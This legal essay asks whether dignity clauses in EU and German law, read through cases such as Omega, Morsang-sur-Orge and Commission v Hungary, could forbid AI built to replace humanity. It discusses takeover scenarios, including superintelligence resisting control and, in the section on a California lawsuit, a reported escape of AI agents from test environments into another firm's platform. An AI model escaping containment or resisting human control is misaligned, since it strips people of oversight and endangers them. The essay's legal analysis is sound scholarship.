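# Could human dignity and human-centric law forbid AI that would displace humanity?

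## The question and the law it turns on

In law, human dignity is the worth that every human being has simply by being human. Article 1 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) and Article 1 of the German constitution, the Basic Law, both declare it inviolable. Since 2024 Europe has also had law written specifically for artificial intelligence. One purpose of the European Union's AI Act is to promote "human-centric" AI, and a treaty of the Council of Europe, a separate organisation, directs states to consider moratoria and bans on some uses of AI. It is unsettled whether any of these provisions could forbid developing AI that would displace humanity.

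Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, examined what international law requires of states on this issue and found that neither the AI Act nor the treaty directly addresses the risk of human extinction. A lawyer seeking a ban under existing law would therefore have to rely on more general wording. Dignity is the natural place to start, but its meaning is unclear. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, found that the AI Act uses the word six times without defining it.

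### A company, a resident and three outcomes

Suppose a company in the EU announces that it will train an AI system meant to take over from humanity. A resident asks a court to stop the company. The resident has not been harmed yet and faces no greater danger than the neighbours.

A judge would want to know what the company means by "take over", because the phrase covers at least three outcomes. One is forced extinction, in which the system kills everyone, on purpose or as a side effect. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine built to make paperclips, which could devastate humanity without malice, just by pursuing a badly specified goal too efficiently.

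Another is permanent loss of human control. People stay alive but can never again switch the system off, correct it or overrule it. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, points out that licences, liability and sanctions all depend on a state that can compel obedience, and that a superintelligence (a system that outstrips humans in almost every field) might foresee and neutralise any attempt to compel it. People might keep all their rights on paper, but whether they enjoyed them would depend on how the system behaved, and courts could do little about it.

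The remaining outcome is peaceful replacement, without killing or coercion. Over a century or two, people might hand jobs, public offices and finally government to AI systems because the systems do the work better. People might also have fewer and fewer children because they prefer other things, until the last humans die old and well cared for.

Peaceful replacement is the hard case for a lawyer because a right must belong to someone. A court can ask who died in a case about killing, or whom the defendant forced in a case about coercion. If humanity is replaced peacefully, there may be no victim to identify. The people who lived kept all their rights, and those who might have come after them never existed, so they never had rights that anyone could violate.

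A case in which everyone agrees and nobody is harmed is useful because it separates two questions that are mixed together in messier cases. The first is whether the company harms people, and the second is whether the law forbids the end of humanity, or its retirement, even when nobody is harmed. A real handover might never go so smoothly. If everyone agreed, the resident would not sue, and real transitions usually leave somebody worse off, in which case the ordinary law of individual rights applies again.

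### Two readings of dignity

Dignity clauses can be read as protecting persons one at a time. On this individual reading, they support a ban only where the project would harm persons or put them in serious enough danger. This fits the usual account of where the legal idea came from. Rueda and colleagues trace it to Christian teaching and to Kant, who held that one must treat beings with dignity as ends in themselves and never as mere means, and they date its legal prominence to the aftermath of the Second World War. They also argue that if human worth is truly inviolable, nothing can take it away, so talk of AI "threatening" dignity is loose. A violation can only mean that someone treated a person as though they had no such worth. Forced extinction would therefore violate the dignity of billions of people, while peaceful replacement would violate no one's.

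On the collective reading, the same clauses also protect humankind. German lawyers and ethicists call the underlying idea *Gattungswürde*, or species dignity. This reading has two versions, one protecting humanity's continued existence and the other its standing as the author of its own affairs. A humanity that lived safely and comfortably under machines it could not overrule would satisfy the existence version but not the authorship version. Chesterman comes close to the authorship version when he asks whether humanity will still decide who counts as a legal person, but he raises this as a concern about the future of law, not as an interpretation of any dignity clause.

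The collective reading needs a premise that the individual reading does not, because the worth of each human being does not by itself imply that there must always be human beings, or that they must be in charge. Similarly, a rule that every child must go to school does not require that there be children. Supporters of the collective reading have to find the missing premise in a text, a judgment or the drafting history. They have some material in Chesterman's list of existing red lines, which includes human cloning along with biological and chemical weapons. A ban on cloning is at least not obviously a rule about injuring a particular person.

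Rueda and colleagues would be wary of relying on dignity here. They recall that critics in bioethics called it a "conversation stopper" because people used it to rule out technologies without giving reasons, and they think it often stands in for something more concrete, such as equality, autonomy or the avoidance of harm. If they are right, a judge should press the resident to name the concrete value at stake. The resident could do so easily for extinction and loss of control, but for peaceful replacement the only candidate is the continuation of humanity, which is what is in dispute. However, Rueda and colleagues are writing about ethical debate, and a court cannot refuse to apply a dignity clause because philosophers find the word vague.

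### Which law binds whom

Two organisations, which newcomers often confuse, make most of the relevant European law. The European Union has 27 member states and passes legislation that applies inside them. The Council of Europe has 46, including every EU state as well as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Turkey, and works through treaties, which bind the states that join them. National constitutions are a further source of law.

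| Layer | Origin | Whom it binds | Court with the last word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Charter | EU | EU institutions; member states when they implement EU law | Court of Justice, Luxembourg |
| EU legislation, such as the AI Act | EU | States, and often companies directly | Court of Justice, Luxembourg |
| National constitutions, such as the Basic Law | Each state | Above all, that state's own authorities | The national constitutional or supreme court |
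| European Convention on Human Rights | Council of Europe | All 46 member states | European Court of Human Rights, Strasbourg |
| Other treaties, such as the Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe | States that ratify them | Usually none |

The Charter has limited reach, although it has the same legal value as the EU's founding treaties and so looks like the resident's strongest legal argument. FRA's *Article 51*, a page from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, gives the clause that sets these limits, along with the official Explanations. The Explanations are notes from the body that drafted the Charter, and they guide its interpretation but are not law. Under Article 51, the Charter always binds EU institutions, but it binds member states "only when they are implementing Union law". It also gives the EU no new powers or tasks.

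Much depends on the word "implementing". *Field of Application of the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2021), a fact sheet from the Court of Justice of the European Union, covers the cases. In *Åkerberg Fransson* (2013), Swedish prosecutors charged a man with tax fraud after the tax authority had penalised him for the same false declarations, and the Swedish court asked whether the Charter's rule against double punishment applied. The Court of Justice held that the Charter covered the case because part of it concerned value added tax, and EU law obliges states to collect that tax and prevent evasion.

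In *Julián Hernández* (2014), by contrast, the Charter did not apply. Spanish workers with an insolvent employer claimed back pay from the state. The EU had powers in the field and a directive on insolvent employers, but the Spanish rule served a different purpose, which was to compensate people for court proceedings that lasted more than 60 working days. Judges ask, among other things, whether the national rule is meant to carry out an EU provision, whether it has aims of its own, and whether EU law contains specific rules on the matter. Likewise, according to the European e-Justice Portal, a treaty article that merely allows the EU to legislate does not make the Charter apply, but a regulation or directive passed under that article can.

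This makes the resident's case harder. An authority that enforces the AI Act is implementing EU law and must respect the Charter in doing so. But if no EU rule governs what the company is doing, a state that does not intervene is probably not implementing EU law, and then the Charter does not apply. Nor can the resident argue that dignity gives the EU a new power to ban the project. Article 51 also does not mention companies, although the Court of Justice has applied some Charter rights directly between private parties, which lawyers call horizontal direct effect.

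The other layers do not have this gap. The Basic Law binds German authorities, and the European Convention on Human Rights binds its member states, whether or not EU law is involved. But the Convention has no article on dignity, so a claimant would have to argue from the right to life or the right to private life. Verfassungsblog's *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (2025) describes the case law on AI as being at an early stage and likely to develop case by case in the Strasbourg court.

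### What the resident would have to show

Human rights law distinguishes a duty to respect from a duty to protect. The first forbids a state to violate a right itself, and the second requires it to guard people against violations by others, for instance by regulating a dangerous factory. If a government ran the takeover project, a resident could sue it under the duty to respect alone. Because a private company runs the project, a resident who sues the state has to rely on the duty to protect.

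Druzin and colleagues make the fullest argument of this kind, based on the right to life. They combine that right with the precautionary principle, under which states should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when the possible harm is irreversible. They accept that experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction, but argue that the harm would be so great that even a low or unknown probability legally obliges states to act. The argument is weakest in treating the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, since they acknowledge that its exact contours remain in dispute. Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only forced extinction and not peaceful replacement, because it rests on each person's right not to die.

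It also yields a duty to regulate, which is less than a duty to ban. A rule can permit a ban without requiring one. If a parliament has already outlawed the project and the company challenges the law, the state needs only a rule that permits the ban. The resident in the example faces a legislature that has done nothing, and has to show that the law requires a ban. A court will find it much easier to uphold a ban than to order a parliament to pass one. Chesterman discusses laws that states could enact to prohibit systems capable of unrestricted self-learning, self-replication or forming their own goals. He doubts how well they would work, since developers might move offshore and lawyers would struggle to define the threshold.

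For every judgment, statute or treaty clause that might support the claim, then, the resident's lawyer has five questions to ask:

1. Whom does it protect: each person, or humankind as well?
2. Whom does it bind: EU institutions, states, or private companies too?
3. What conduct does it cover? A rule about selling or using AI may not reach a company that is still only training it.
4. Does it require a ban, or only allow one?
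5. Can anything outweigh the protection? The company will invoke its freedom to do research and business, and for most rights courts apply a proportionality test, which asks whether a limit on a right serves a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary, and does not cost more than it achieves.

No court is known to have ruled on whether dignity forbids the displacement of humanity by AI. The nearest pending case is in California, where four nonprofit groups asked the Superior Court in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents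 escaped their test environments and broke into another company's platform. It then quotes the companies' leaders on the danger, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going very badly at about 25 per cent.

The groups seek a remedy close to the one the European resident wants, an order that halts development by private firms before the worst has happened. Their legal basis is quite different, a state law against unfair competition. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems, and that the groups have had to divert money and staff from other work. They warn of extinction and permanent loss of control, but their theory would not cover peaceful replacement, because it would not endanger anyone's health or interfere with anyone's property.

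## The EU Charter's dignity articles and its ban on reproductive cloning

In the EU, the resident would probably start from Title I of the Charter, "Dignity", which contains five articles. Article 1 reads, "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." Articles 2 to 5 deal with more specific wrongs.

| Article | Whom it names | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nobody | Dignity is inviolable and must be respected and protected |
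| 2 | "Everyone", "no one" | Right to life; no death penalty |
| 3 | "Everyone", then a list that names nobody | Physical and mental integrity; in medicine and biology, informed consent and bans on eugenic practices, on making the human body a source of financial gain and on reproductive cloning |
| 4 | "No one" | No torture or inhuman or degrading treatment |
| 5 | "No one" | No slavery, servitude or forced labour; no human trafficking |

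Article 2 covers forced extinction because it protects each person's right to life. Article 5's ban on servitude would not cover permanent loss of control to a machine that governed people without making them work for it. A lawyer might argue that people who can never overrule a machine live in servitude, but the word has the same meaning in the Charter as in the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Strasbourg court has defined it as a coerced obligation to provide services. A case against peaceful replacement could rely only on Article 1 and the cloning ban.

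The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 1* reproduces the official Explanation of the dignity clause. The drafters call dignity "not only a fundamental right in itself" but also the real basis of the other rights. They conclude that nobody may use a Charter right to harm another person's dignity, and that authorities must respect dignity even when they restrict another right, because dignity is part of the substance of every Charter right.

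### The case for reading Article 1 collectively

The drafters named no holder of a right in Article 1, although they wrote "everyone" or "no one" in each of the next four articles. Lomaka (2026), in *Conceptualization of Human Dignity in European Union Law*, notes that the EU's founding treaty and the Charter both refer to "human dignity" and not to "the human person". She takes this as a sign that the drafters wanted the broadest version of the idea, with an objective side as well as a subjective one. A subjective right is a claim that somebody holds, while an objective norm binds the authorities whether or not anybody has a claim. The resident needs an objective norm if peaceful replacement has no victim.

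The word "protected" also helps the resident, who needs a duty to protect because the company is private. Because dignity is inviolable, the company could not argue that its freedom of research outweighs it. The drafters noted in their Explanation of Article 13, which covers that freedom, that people must exercise it with regard to Article 1.

The cloning ban is an example. The drafters finished the Charter in 2000 and prohibited human reproductive cloning before anyone had done it. It is also hard to say whom the ban protects. The person whose cells a laboratory copies may have agreed. The clone would not exist without the cloning, so it is odd to say that cloning made the clone worse off (philosophers call this the non-identity problem). A post on the HDRF Blog, hosted by the University of Exeter, notes that Article 3 does not mention what rights a clone would have. The resident can argue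 that if the ban does not protect any individual, the drafters must have been protecting something about humanity, and that a technology meant to end humanity threatens it far more than a cloned baby would.

The ban's origins support this. According to the Explanation of Article 3, its principles come from the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, opened for signature in Oviedo in 1997, and from the convention's protocol on cloning. In the Oviedo Convention's preamble, the states declare that they must respect the human being "both as an individual and as a member of the human species". This is probably the phrase in the Charter's background that best supports extending dignity to the species. The Charter's own preamble contains a weaker counterpart, in which the European Union declares that enjoying the rights entails duties "to the human community and to future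 generations".

### Problems with the collective reading

The same documents also contain much that suggests dignity belongs to individuals. In explaining Article 1, the drafters wrote of "the dignity of the human person" and of harm to "another person". They also quoted the preamble of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which recognises the dignity and equal rights of "all members of the human family", rather than of the family itself. The absence of "everyone" from Article 1 is weak evidence against this reading. Lomaka finds the article close to the opening of the German Basic Law, and a solemn opening sentence may leave out the holder of dignity simply because the articles after it name one.

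The preambles also offer little support for a ban on AI that would displace humanity. The Charter's preamble places duties to future generations on people who enjoy Charter rights, but it gives future generations no claim. It also places "the individual" at the heart of the EU's activities. The Oviedo Convention's preamble refers to the human being as a member of the human species, but that member is still an individual, and Article 2 puts the interests of the human being above the sole interest of society or science.

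Cloning would also create a person who might be wronged by it, whereas peaceful replacement would not, and this weakens the analogy. In the preamble to the cloning protocol, the states objected that deliberately creating genetically identical people instrumentalises human beings, that is, uses them as tools for somebody else's ends. On that account, the victim is the cloned child, who would have to live as a copy that somebody ordered. One can doubt whether cloning wrongs the child, who would not otherwise have existed (the non-identity problem), but the child is at least a possible victim.

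Alongside the cloning ban, the Charter bans eugenic practices. The drafters explained that they had in mind organised programmes such as sterilisation campaigns, forced pregnancy and compulsory ethnic marriage. A company's plan to end humanity by sterilising people would come close to what they described, but people choosing to have fewer children because they prefer other things would not.

Lawyers also often infer that when a law expressly bans one thing, similar things remain lawful. The inference is not automatic here, because the list in Article 3 begins with "in particular" and so is open to additions. But Lewik's *The right to protection against the reproductive cloning of human beings*, an entry in a catalogue of rights, states that the ban applies "in the fields of medicine and biology". Any addition would have to belong to those fields, and training an AI system normally does not.

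The drafters' comments on other kinds of cloning damage the resident's case even more. Scientists can clone human embryos for research without intending to produce a child. According to the Explanation, the Charter neither authorises nor prohibits this, and legislatures are free to prohibit it. So the drafters did not treat Article 1 as prohibiting even the technique closest to the one they had just banned. If a court took the same approach to AI, a parliament could ban the company's project without breaching the Charter's dignity articles, but the resident could not use those articles to force a ban.

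### How the Court of Justice uses Article 1

The Court of Justice has rarely relied on the dignity clause. Eurac Research reports that it does so once or twice a year and relies on other Charter rights about five times as often on average, because more specific rights already contain much of what dignity protects. Lomaka traces the Court's first mention of respect for dignity to *P v S* (1996), in which an employer had dismissed an employee because of gender reassignment. The judges wrote that tolerating such discrimination would fail to respect the dignity of the person dismissed.

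Asylum law has produced the clearest rulings. In *Haqbin* (2019), an Afghan boy who had come to Belgium without his parents took part in a brawl at a reception centre, and the director excluded him for 15 days. He said he spent some nights in a Brussels park and others with friends or acquaintances. An EU directive on reception conditions allowed states to punish serious breaches of a centre's rules but required them to ensure a dignified standard of living. The Court of Justice read the directive in the light of Article 1 and held that a state may not punish an asylum seeker by withdrawing housing, food or clothing, even temporarily. It reasoned that dignity requires that no one be left too poor to meet their most basic needs. The authorities could still move him to another centre or house him separately from other residents.

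*Haqbin* gives some substance to the word "protected", because Belgium had to provide for Haqbin and could not simply hand him a list of private shelters. But it had to provide only a minimum for one person in its care, and the duty came from a directive that the judges interpreted with the help of Article 1. The resident in the AI example is not destitute, and no directive gives residents a right to a future under human control.

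Other cases also use dignity to protect individuals. In a case from the Netherlands, the Court held that officials may not accept films of sexual acts, or the results of "tests", as proof that an asylum seeker is gay, because such evidence by its nature infringes dignity. *When Equal Treatment is Not Enough* examines the effect of *C.G.* (2021), which concerned a mother of two who had moved to Northern Ireland, left a violent partner and had no money. The Court allowed the authorities to refuse her the benefit she had applied for, but told them to check first that she and her children could still live in dignified conditions. *Migrating with Dignity* argues that dignity could go further and give courts a firmer basis for deciding how far migrants' rights extend, though these would still be the rights of individual migrants.

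### *Commission v Hungary*

The Court first found a breach of Article 1 on 21 April 2026, in *Commission v Hungary* (C-769/22), as De Groot (2026) reports in *Hungary’s anti-LGBTI law and EU values*. A 2021 Hungarian law, ostensibly meant to protect children, had restricted content portraying or promoting homosexuality, gender reassignment or a gender identity different from a person's sex at birth. The restrictions covered depictions of everyday life as well as sexual material, and the law also toughened measures against paedophile offenders. The European Commission claimed that Hungary had infringed several Charter rights, including dignity, and Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which lists the Union's founding values.

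An Advocate General gives the judges an independent, non-binding opinion before they decide such a case. In her opinion for the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025), Advocate General Ćapeta described non-discrimination, free expression and private life as more concrete expressions of dignity. She argued that a state violates dignity whenever it restricts such a right without justification. Hungary had restricted all three without justification, so in her view it had also violated Article 1. This reading makes the dignity clause easy to apply but almost redundant, because a claimant must first win under another right. The resident's difficulty with peaceful replacement is that no other right seems to cover it.

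The Court of Justice of the European Union gave separate reasons for its finding on dignity. According to its press release on the judgment, *Values of the European Union* (2026), Hungary had treated a group of people who form an integral part of society as a threat to it, solely because of their gender identity or sexual orientation. By stigmatising them, the law created or reinforced their social "invisibility" and so violated their dignity. The Court also confirmed that dignity is absolute, so no public interest could justify the breach.

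The reasoning takes up only four paragraphs. Martín Rodríguez (2026), in *La historia interminable de los valores europeos*, considers it correct but incomplete, and regrets that the judges relied only on stigma and did not explore how a breach of dignity relates to breaches of other rights. The judges had already found, on the same facts, that Hungary violated the rights to private life and free expression and the ban on discrimination. *Commission v Hungary* therefore establishes that a court can find a separate breach of Article 1, but leaves open whether Article 1 could decide a case by itself.

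The resident could try to build on the idea of invisibility. Martín Rodríguez reads it as a form of dehumanisation, in which the state denies that people are human beings by refusing to recognise them as part of society. One might say something similar of a world where machines make every important decision and no longer need to consider human opinion. But the Hungarian law singled out a minority and suggested they were dangerous. Under the company's plan, everybody would lose authority together, and nobody would rank below anyone else. The state's positive duties would not help the resident either. Lobina and Martínez (2026) note that the Court reaffirmed a duty to ensure respect for each person's right to develop a sexual identity, but that duty belongs to the right to private life.

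The Commission did not have to identify a victim in this case. Ćapeta explained that in such proceedings the judges review legislation in the abstract and ask whether it could breach people's rights. In a dispute about AI, that would suit a claim about humanity as a whole, but only the Commission or another member state can bring the action, and only against a member state.

The Charter applied because the Hungarian rules restricted services such as broadcasting and advertising, which EU law regulates. A national law banning the company's project could well restrict services too, and the company could then invoke its Charter rights against the ban. A government that does nothing restricts no services, so on this point the Charter is easier to use against a ban than in favour of one.

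Hungary also relied on the precautionary principle, but the judges rejected the argument. Ćapeta accepted that a state might rely on it, but she required at least some initial scientific evidence that the risk is probable, and Hungary had offered none. A state that banned the AI project would have more evidence to offer. Still, her standard is stricter than the one Druzin and colleagues propose, under which even an unknown probability of extinction obliges states to act.

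Article 2 of the treaty also makes respect for human dignity a value of the Union. The Court held for the first time that the values in Article 2 bind member states and EU institutions in their own right, and that a state can infringe them separately from any other rule. A value does not need a holder, so this part of the judgment is attractive to anyone defending the collective reading. However, only a "manifest and particularly serious" breach counts, and the Court found one in Hungary's case because of what the law did to "some members of society". De Groot thinks the judgment leaves open many questions about when the Court can find such a breach, and Martín Rodríguez says it is uncertain, among other things, whether individuals can rely on Article 2 at all. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, the judges never expressly connected their earlier dignity finding with the breach of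 the Union's values.

### A right, a principle or a value

Scholars disagree about what kind of norm Article 1 contains. In the Explanation, dignity is a right and the basis of other rights. In the treaty it is a value, and in *Omega* (2004), a case about a game that simulated killing, the Court treated it as a general principle of EU law. Lomaka accepts all three descriptions but concludes that dignity still lacks concrete legal content. Neagoe would prefer judges to treat it as a principle they can routinely use to interpret other rules. Schouppe, in *The Notion of Human Dignity According to the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, argues instead that dignity has an innate core that lawyers' various uses of the word do not fully capture.

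It matters to the resident whether Article 1 is a right, a principle of interpretation or a value. If it is a right, only a person whose own dignity is at stake can enforce it, which brings back the individual reading. If it is a principle of interpretation, the resident first needs another rule to interpret, perhaps one in the AI Act. If it is a value, it could cover humankind and so best fits a claim on humanity's behalf, but it gives an individual the weakest position in court because it is unclear who may bring a case. The Court has used all three descriptions and need not choose between them, but it has not yet combined them into a right that an individual can enforce on behalf of humanity.

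Judges also have a reason to be cautious about dignity because it is absolute. They can define most other rights broadly and use proportionality to decide hard cases, but Article 1 allows no such balancing. If gradually handing decisions to machines violated dignity, no benefit in medicine or safety could justify it, and a court would have to say exactly where acceptable delegation ends.

Courts have had little help in drawing that line. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) examined the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act and criticised the lack of worked-out criteria for regulators to decide when an AI system violates dignity. Judges can decide case by case after the event, but regulators who want to prevent harm need a test in advance. Orwat and colleagues suggested several elements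 for such a test, including consent, humiliation, manipulation, a person's capacity for self-determination and the object formula, the German test that forbids treating someone as a mere object. They were considering software that sorts people by scores, for example to predict whether a borrower will repay or an offender will reoffend.

Four years later, in *Human Dignity and Quantified Self*, di Carpegna Brivio (2026) still describes the exact legal extent of dignity as an open question. She hopes dignity can become the main legal tool for dealing with new technology, but the danger she describes is again to individuals, whom algorithms treat as members of a statistical category.

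Avbelj's *Human Rights Protection in Algorithmic Society* comes closer to addressing the displacement of humanity. He argues that humans have lost their monopoly over making social reality, because AI now produces ideas and texts that shape how people think. He also expects the singularity to transform human dignity profoundly. He describes it as a period when technology exceeds human abilities so far that people can neither understand nor control it. But he locates the core of dignity in self-actualisation, which each person pursues in their own life, and he observes that neither the AI Act nor the Council of Europe's AI treaty gives individuals new rights. He leaves the courts to work out what existing rights mean when machines help run society.

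## The Omega judgment: banning a game that simulated killing

In *Omega* (2004), the Court of Justice let a German city ban a commercial game that simulated killing, on the ground that it offended human dignity, although nobody had complained of being degraded. A government that wanted to outlaw the company's project would probably cite this case first.

Omega was a German company that opened a "laserdrome" in Bonn in August 1994. Customers went through a maze with laser devices built like sub-machine guns and fired at sensors. According to the judgment, which Trüe reprints in *Introduction to EU Law*, some residents opposed the project before it opened, and the city's police authority warned Omega that it would step in if customers could "play at killing" people. Omega replied that customers would shoot only at fixed sensors in the corridors. Officials then noticed that players also wore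 sensors on their jackets. On 14 September 1994 they banned games with human targets and set a fine of 10,000 marks for each game that broke the ban.

The officials relied on a general power to avert risks to public order, not on any law about games. They believed that simulated killing trivialised violence and so went against fundamental values prevailing in public opinion.

Omega lost at each stage in Germany. By the time the case reached the Federal Administrative Court, the argument was about human dignity under the German constitution. The court said a game can violate dignity by degrading an opponent, which it found was not happening in Bonn, or by awakening or strengthening in the player an attitude that denies each person's right to acknowledgement and respect. It held that acting out killings for fun did the second. The customers' choice to play did not help Omega, because the court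 held that nobody can waive a principle of this rank for entertainment.

### The answer from Luxembourg

EU law applied because Omega took its equipment and the format of the game from a British firm, Pulsar, and the United Kingdom was then a member state. Pulsar marketed the game lawfully at home, and the Bonn order restricted its freedom to provide services to a German customer. The Federal Administrative Court asked whether Germany could impose such a restriction to protect its own constitutional values, or whether a ban based on dignity needed a conception of dignity that every member state shared. The second possibility arose from *Schindler* (1994), a lottery case in which the Court of Justice had mentioned moral and cultural considerations found in all member states.

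Advocate General Stix-Hackl thought a national constitution could not justify a ban by itself, because EU law would then apply differently from one state to the next. According to the Court of Justice's *Opinion of Advocate General Stix-Hackl in Case C-36/02* (2004), a state has to fit its ban into a ground that EU law recognises. Here that ground was public policy, an exception the treaty makes to the free movement of services.

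The judges reasoned the same way. They read the exception narrowly: a state may use it only against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. But they accepted that such threats vary between countries and periods, and left national authorities some discretion. They then held that EU law itself seeks to ensure respect for dignity as a general principle, so protecting it was a legitimate aim. It did not matter that Germany also treats dignity as an independent fundamental right.

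On the question about *Schindler*, the Court held that states need not share one conception of how to protect dignity, and that a ban is not disproportionate merely because another state has chosen a different system. The Court also found the Bonn order no wider than necessary, because it matched the level of protection that the Basic Law seeks to guarantee and covered only the variant of the game with human targets, so Omega could still offer the game with fixed targets.

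The German judges had suggested that dignity was so fundamental that nobody needed to examine proportionality. The Court of Justice still examined it, though briefly. A state that relies on dignity to restrict trade must therefore justify the breadth of its ban, even though it could never justify violating dignity.

### Dignity without a victim

The players wanted to play, and the German judges expressly found that the game did not degrade any opponent. The police were protecting dignity as an objective value rather than enforcing any individual's claim, which makes *Omega* attractive to a lawyer who objects to AI replacing humanity peacefully.

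However, a value that needs no claimant can still be about individuals. The German judges were worried about a refusal to respect "each person". A case note, *Case C-36/02, Omega Spielhallen- und Automatenaufstellungs-GmbH* (2005), treats the judgment as being about protecting "the fundamental rights of individuals". Advocate General Stix-Hackl's opinion can be read as being about either individuals or humanity. Lomaka quotes her description of dignity as an expression of "an element of humanity grounded simply in humanness", but Stix-Hackl was explaining why every human being has rights, not asking whether there must always be human beings. After *Omega*, a state no longer needs a victim to invoke dignity, but it still has to show that respect for persons requires preserving humankind.

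A government might try to base a ban on the attitude a company promotes. If a company announced that its goal was to replace humanity, the government could accuse it of teaching the public that people are obsolete, much as Omega supposedly taught its customers that killing was fun. I doubt this argument would do much to justify a ban.

 

The argument applies more to the company's message than to its machine, so it would not cover a firm that trained the same system without revealing its hopes. Someone could also fully respect every living person and still think that humanity should one day give way to something else.

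### The performer who did not want protection

French law had already gone further, letting mayors ban a show against the wishes of the person it supposedly degraded. Manuel Wackenheim, who has dwarfism, worked from 1991 in events at which discotheque customers threw him onto an air bed. He wore protective clothing and earned 20,000 francs a month. When the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, near Paris, banned one of these events, Wackenheim and the organising company went to court and won. The administrative court in Versailles held that even an affront to dignity could not justify a ban without particular local circumstances. In a parallel case from Aix-en-Provence, the court in Marseille found no affront to dignity.

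France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'Etat, reversed both decisions on 27 October 1995. *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995) held that respect for human dignity is part of the public order that mayors must maintain. The show used a person with a disability as a projectile, so its purpose itself violated dignity. A mayor could ban it even though the performer took part freely, for pay and with safety precautions. In the programme of an anniversary conference, the town of Morsang-sur-Orge (2025) describes the ruling as the first to make dignity a component of public order.

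Wackenheim took his complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He argued that there was no work for people with dwarfism in France, that dignity consists in having a job, and that the ban had therefore damaged his. In *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), the Committee rejected most of the complaint as inadmissible and considered only whether the ban was discriminatory. It found that the ban singled out people with dwarfism for an objective reason, since only they could be thrown, and that France had shown the ban to be necessary to protect public order. The Committee did not have to decide between Wackenheim's idea of dignity and France's.

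These rulings matter for a handover of power that everyone agrees to. If dignity overrides consent, the company could not defend itself by pointing out that people wanted to be replaced. But consent became irrelevant in the French case only because the judges had already found that throwing a man like an object violated his dignity. A court would first have to find that peaceful replacement also violates dignity, and neither *Omega* nor *Morsang-sur-Orge* establishes that.

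### Does this let officials enforce morality?

Wackenheim's lawyer told the Committee that the French ruling revived the notion of "moral order". He asked whether mayors would now censor public morality and courts would rule on citizens' happiness. Inter Gentes' *"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency* presents the case as a clash between human rights based on dignity and those based on agency, people's power to choose for themselves. But both sides appealed to dignity. Rueda and colleagues observe the same pattern in AI ethics, where writers have used the word both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly.

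Patrick Frydman, who gave the French judges an independent opinion before they ruled, had expected the objection. In *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine* (1995), he replied that a victim's consent does not make violence lawful, and that the state often protects people from themselves, for instance by making drivers wear seat belts. He also thought it wrong to humiliate a whole community for one man's benefit, and noted that a national association of people of short stature had condemned the shows.

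The seat belt comparison is weak because seat belts prevent injuries, whereas Frydman found little physical danger in the shows. His point about the community is better because it concerns people who had not consented, and most real attempts to displace humanity would affect such people too. But it fails if everybody agrees to the displacement. A ban would then protect humanity's authority over its own affairs by denying humanity the choice to give it up. A defender could answer that the law also refuses to enforce a contract of slavery, because a free choice that ends all later choices is unlike other free choices. This argument is respectable, but the judges did not make it in either case.

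Frydman conceded that ideas of dignity change. In 1924 the Conseil d'État had upheld a ban on a boxing match because it considered the match contrary to "moral hygiene", and he thought the French of a century earlier would have found erotic shows more shocking than the display of people with deformities. He trusted judges to keep the concept narrow, case by case. But in 2014 the Conseil d'État relied partly on dignity to stop a show by the comedian Dieudonné, in an order that the textbook *L'essentiel du droit administratif général* calls controversial.

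*Commission v Hungary* is better evidence that courts can restrain moral legislation. Hungary, too, restricted services in the name of values. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that protecting children and respecting parents' convictions could in principle justify such restrictions, but held that the Hungarian rules undermined the essence of several Charter rights. It also rejected national identity as an excuse for breaching the Union's values. A state therefore has room to define what dignity requires, within limits that the Court enforces.

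### Could a member state ban the company's project?

If Germany banned the training of AI systems meant to replace humanity, a company that buys computing services from a supplier in another member state could challenge the ban as a restriction on those services. It might not need a signed contract, because the Court heard Omega's case although Omega had no franchise agreement with Pulsar until 1997, almost three years after the order. The Court reasoned that a forward-looking order can restrict future dealings.

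Germany would have to show a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. For forced extinction, it could rely on public security and public health, which the treaty lists alongside public policy, and its case would depend on evidence about the system. It might need less evidence if it relied on dignity. In *Omega*, the judges did not ask for proof that laser games made anyone violent, because the affront lay in the game itself. If training a replacement for humanity is also an affront in itself, the state need not prove that the project will succeed. A court might still hesitate to find a serious threat in a start-up with grand ambitions but very little computing power.

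Keeping a ban on AI narrow would be harder. The Bonn police could tell the offending variant of the game from the harmless one by where the sensors were. An AI system meant to take over may be trained in much the same way as one meant to assist people, and the two may differ only in their developers' plans. A ban that depended on those plans would be easy to evade, and a ban on all powerful systems would be much broader than the order the Court approved. Germany would do best to define the forbidden systems by a feature inspectors can check, such as a design that prevents people from switching the system off.

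Even a lawful ban would protect humanity poorly, because states need not share one conception of dignity and a neighbouring state could welcome the company. This mattered little for a laserdrome, since a game in Britain did not affect the public in Bonn, but a system that displaced humanity would affect Germans wherever the company had trained it. Frydman saw a small version of the problem in France, where the law left each of 36,000 mayors to judge a travelling show, although the meaning of dignity does not vary from town to town. He would have preferred national control alongside the mayors' powers.

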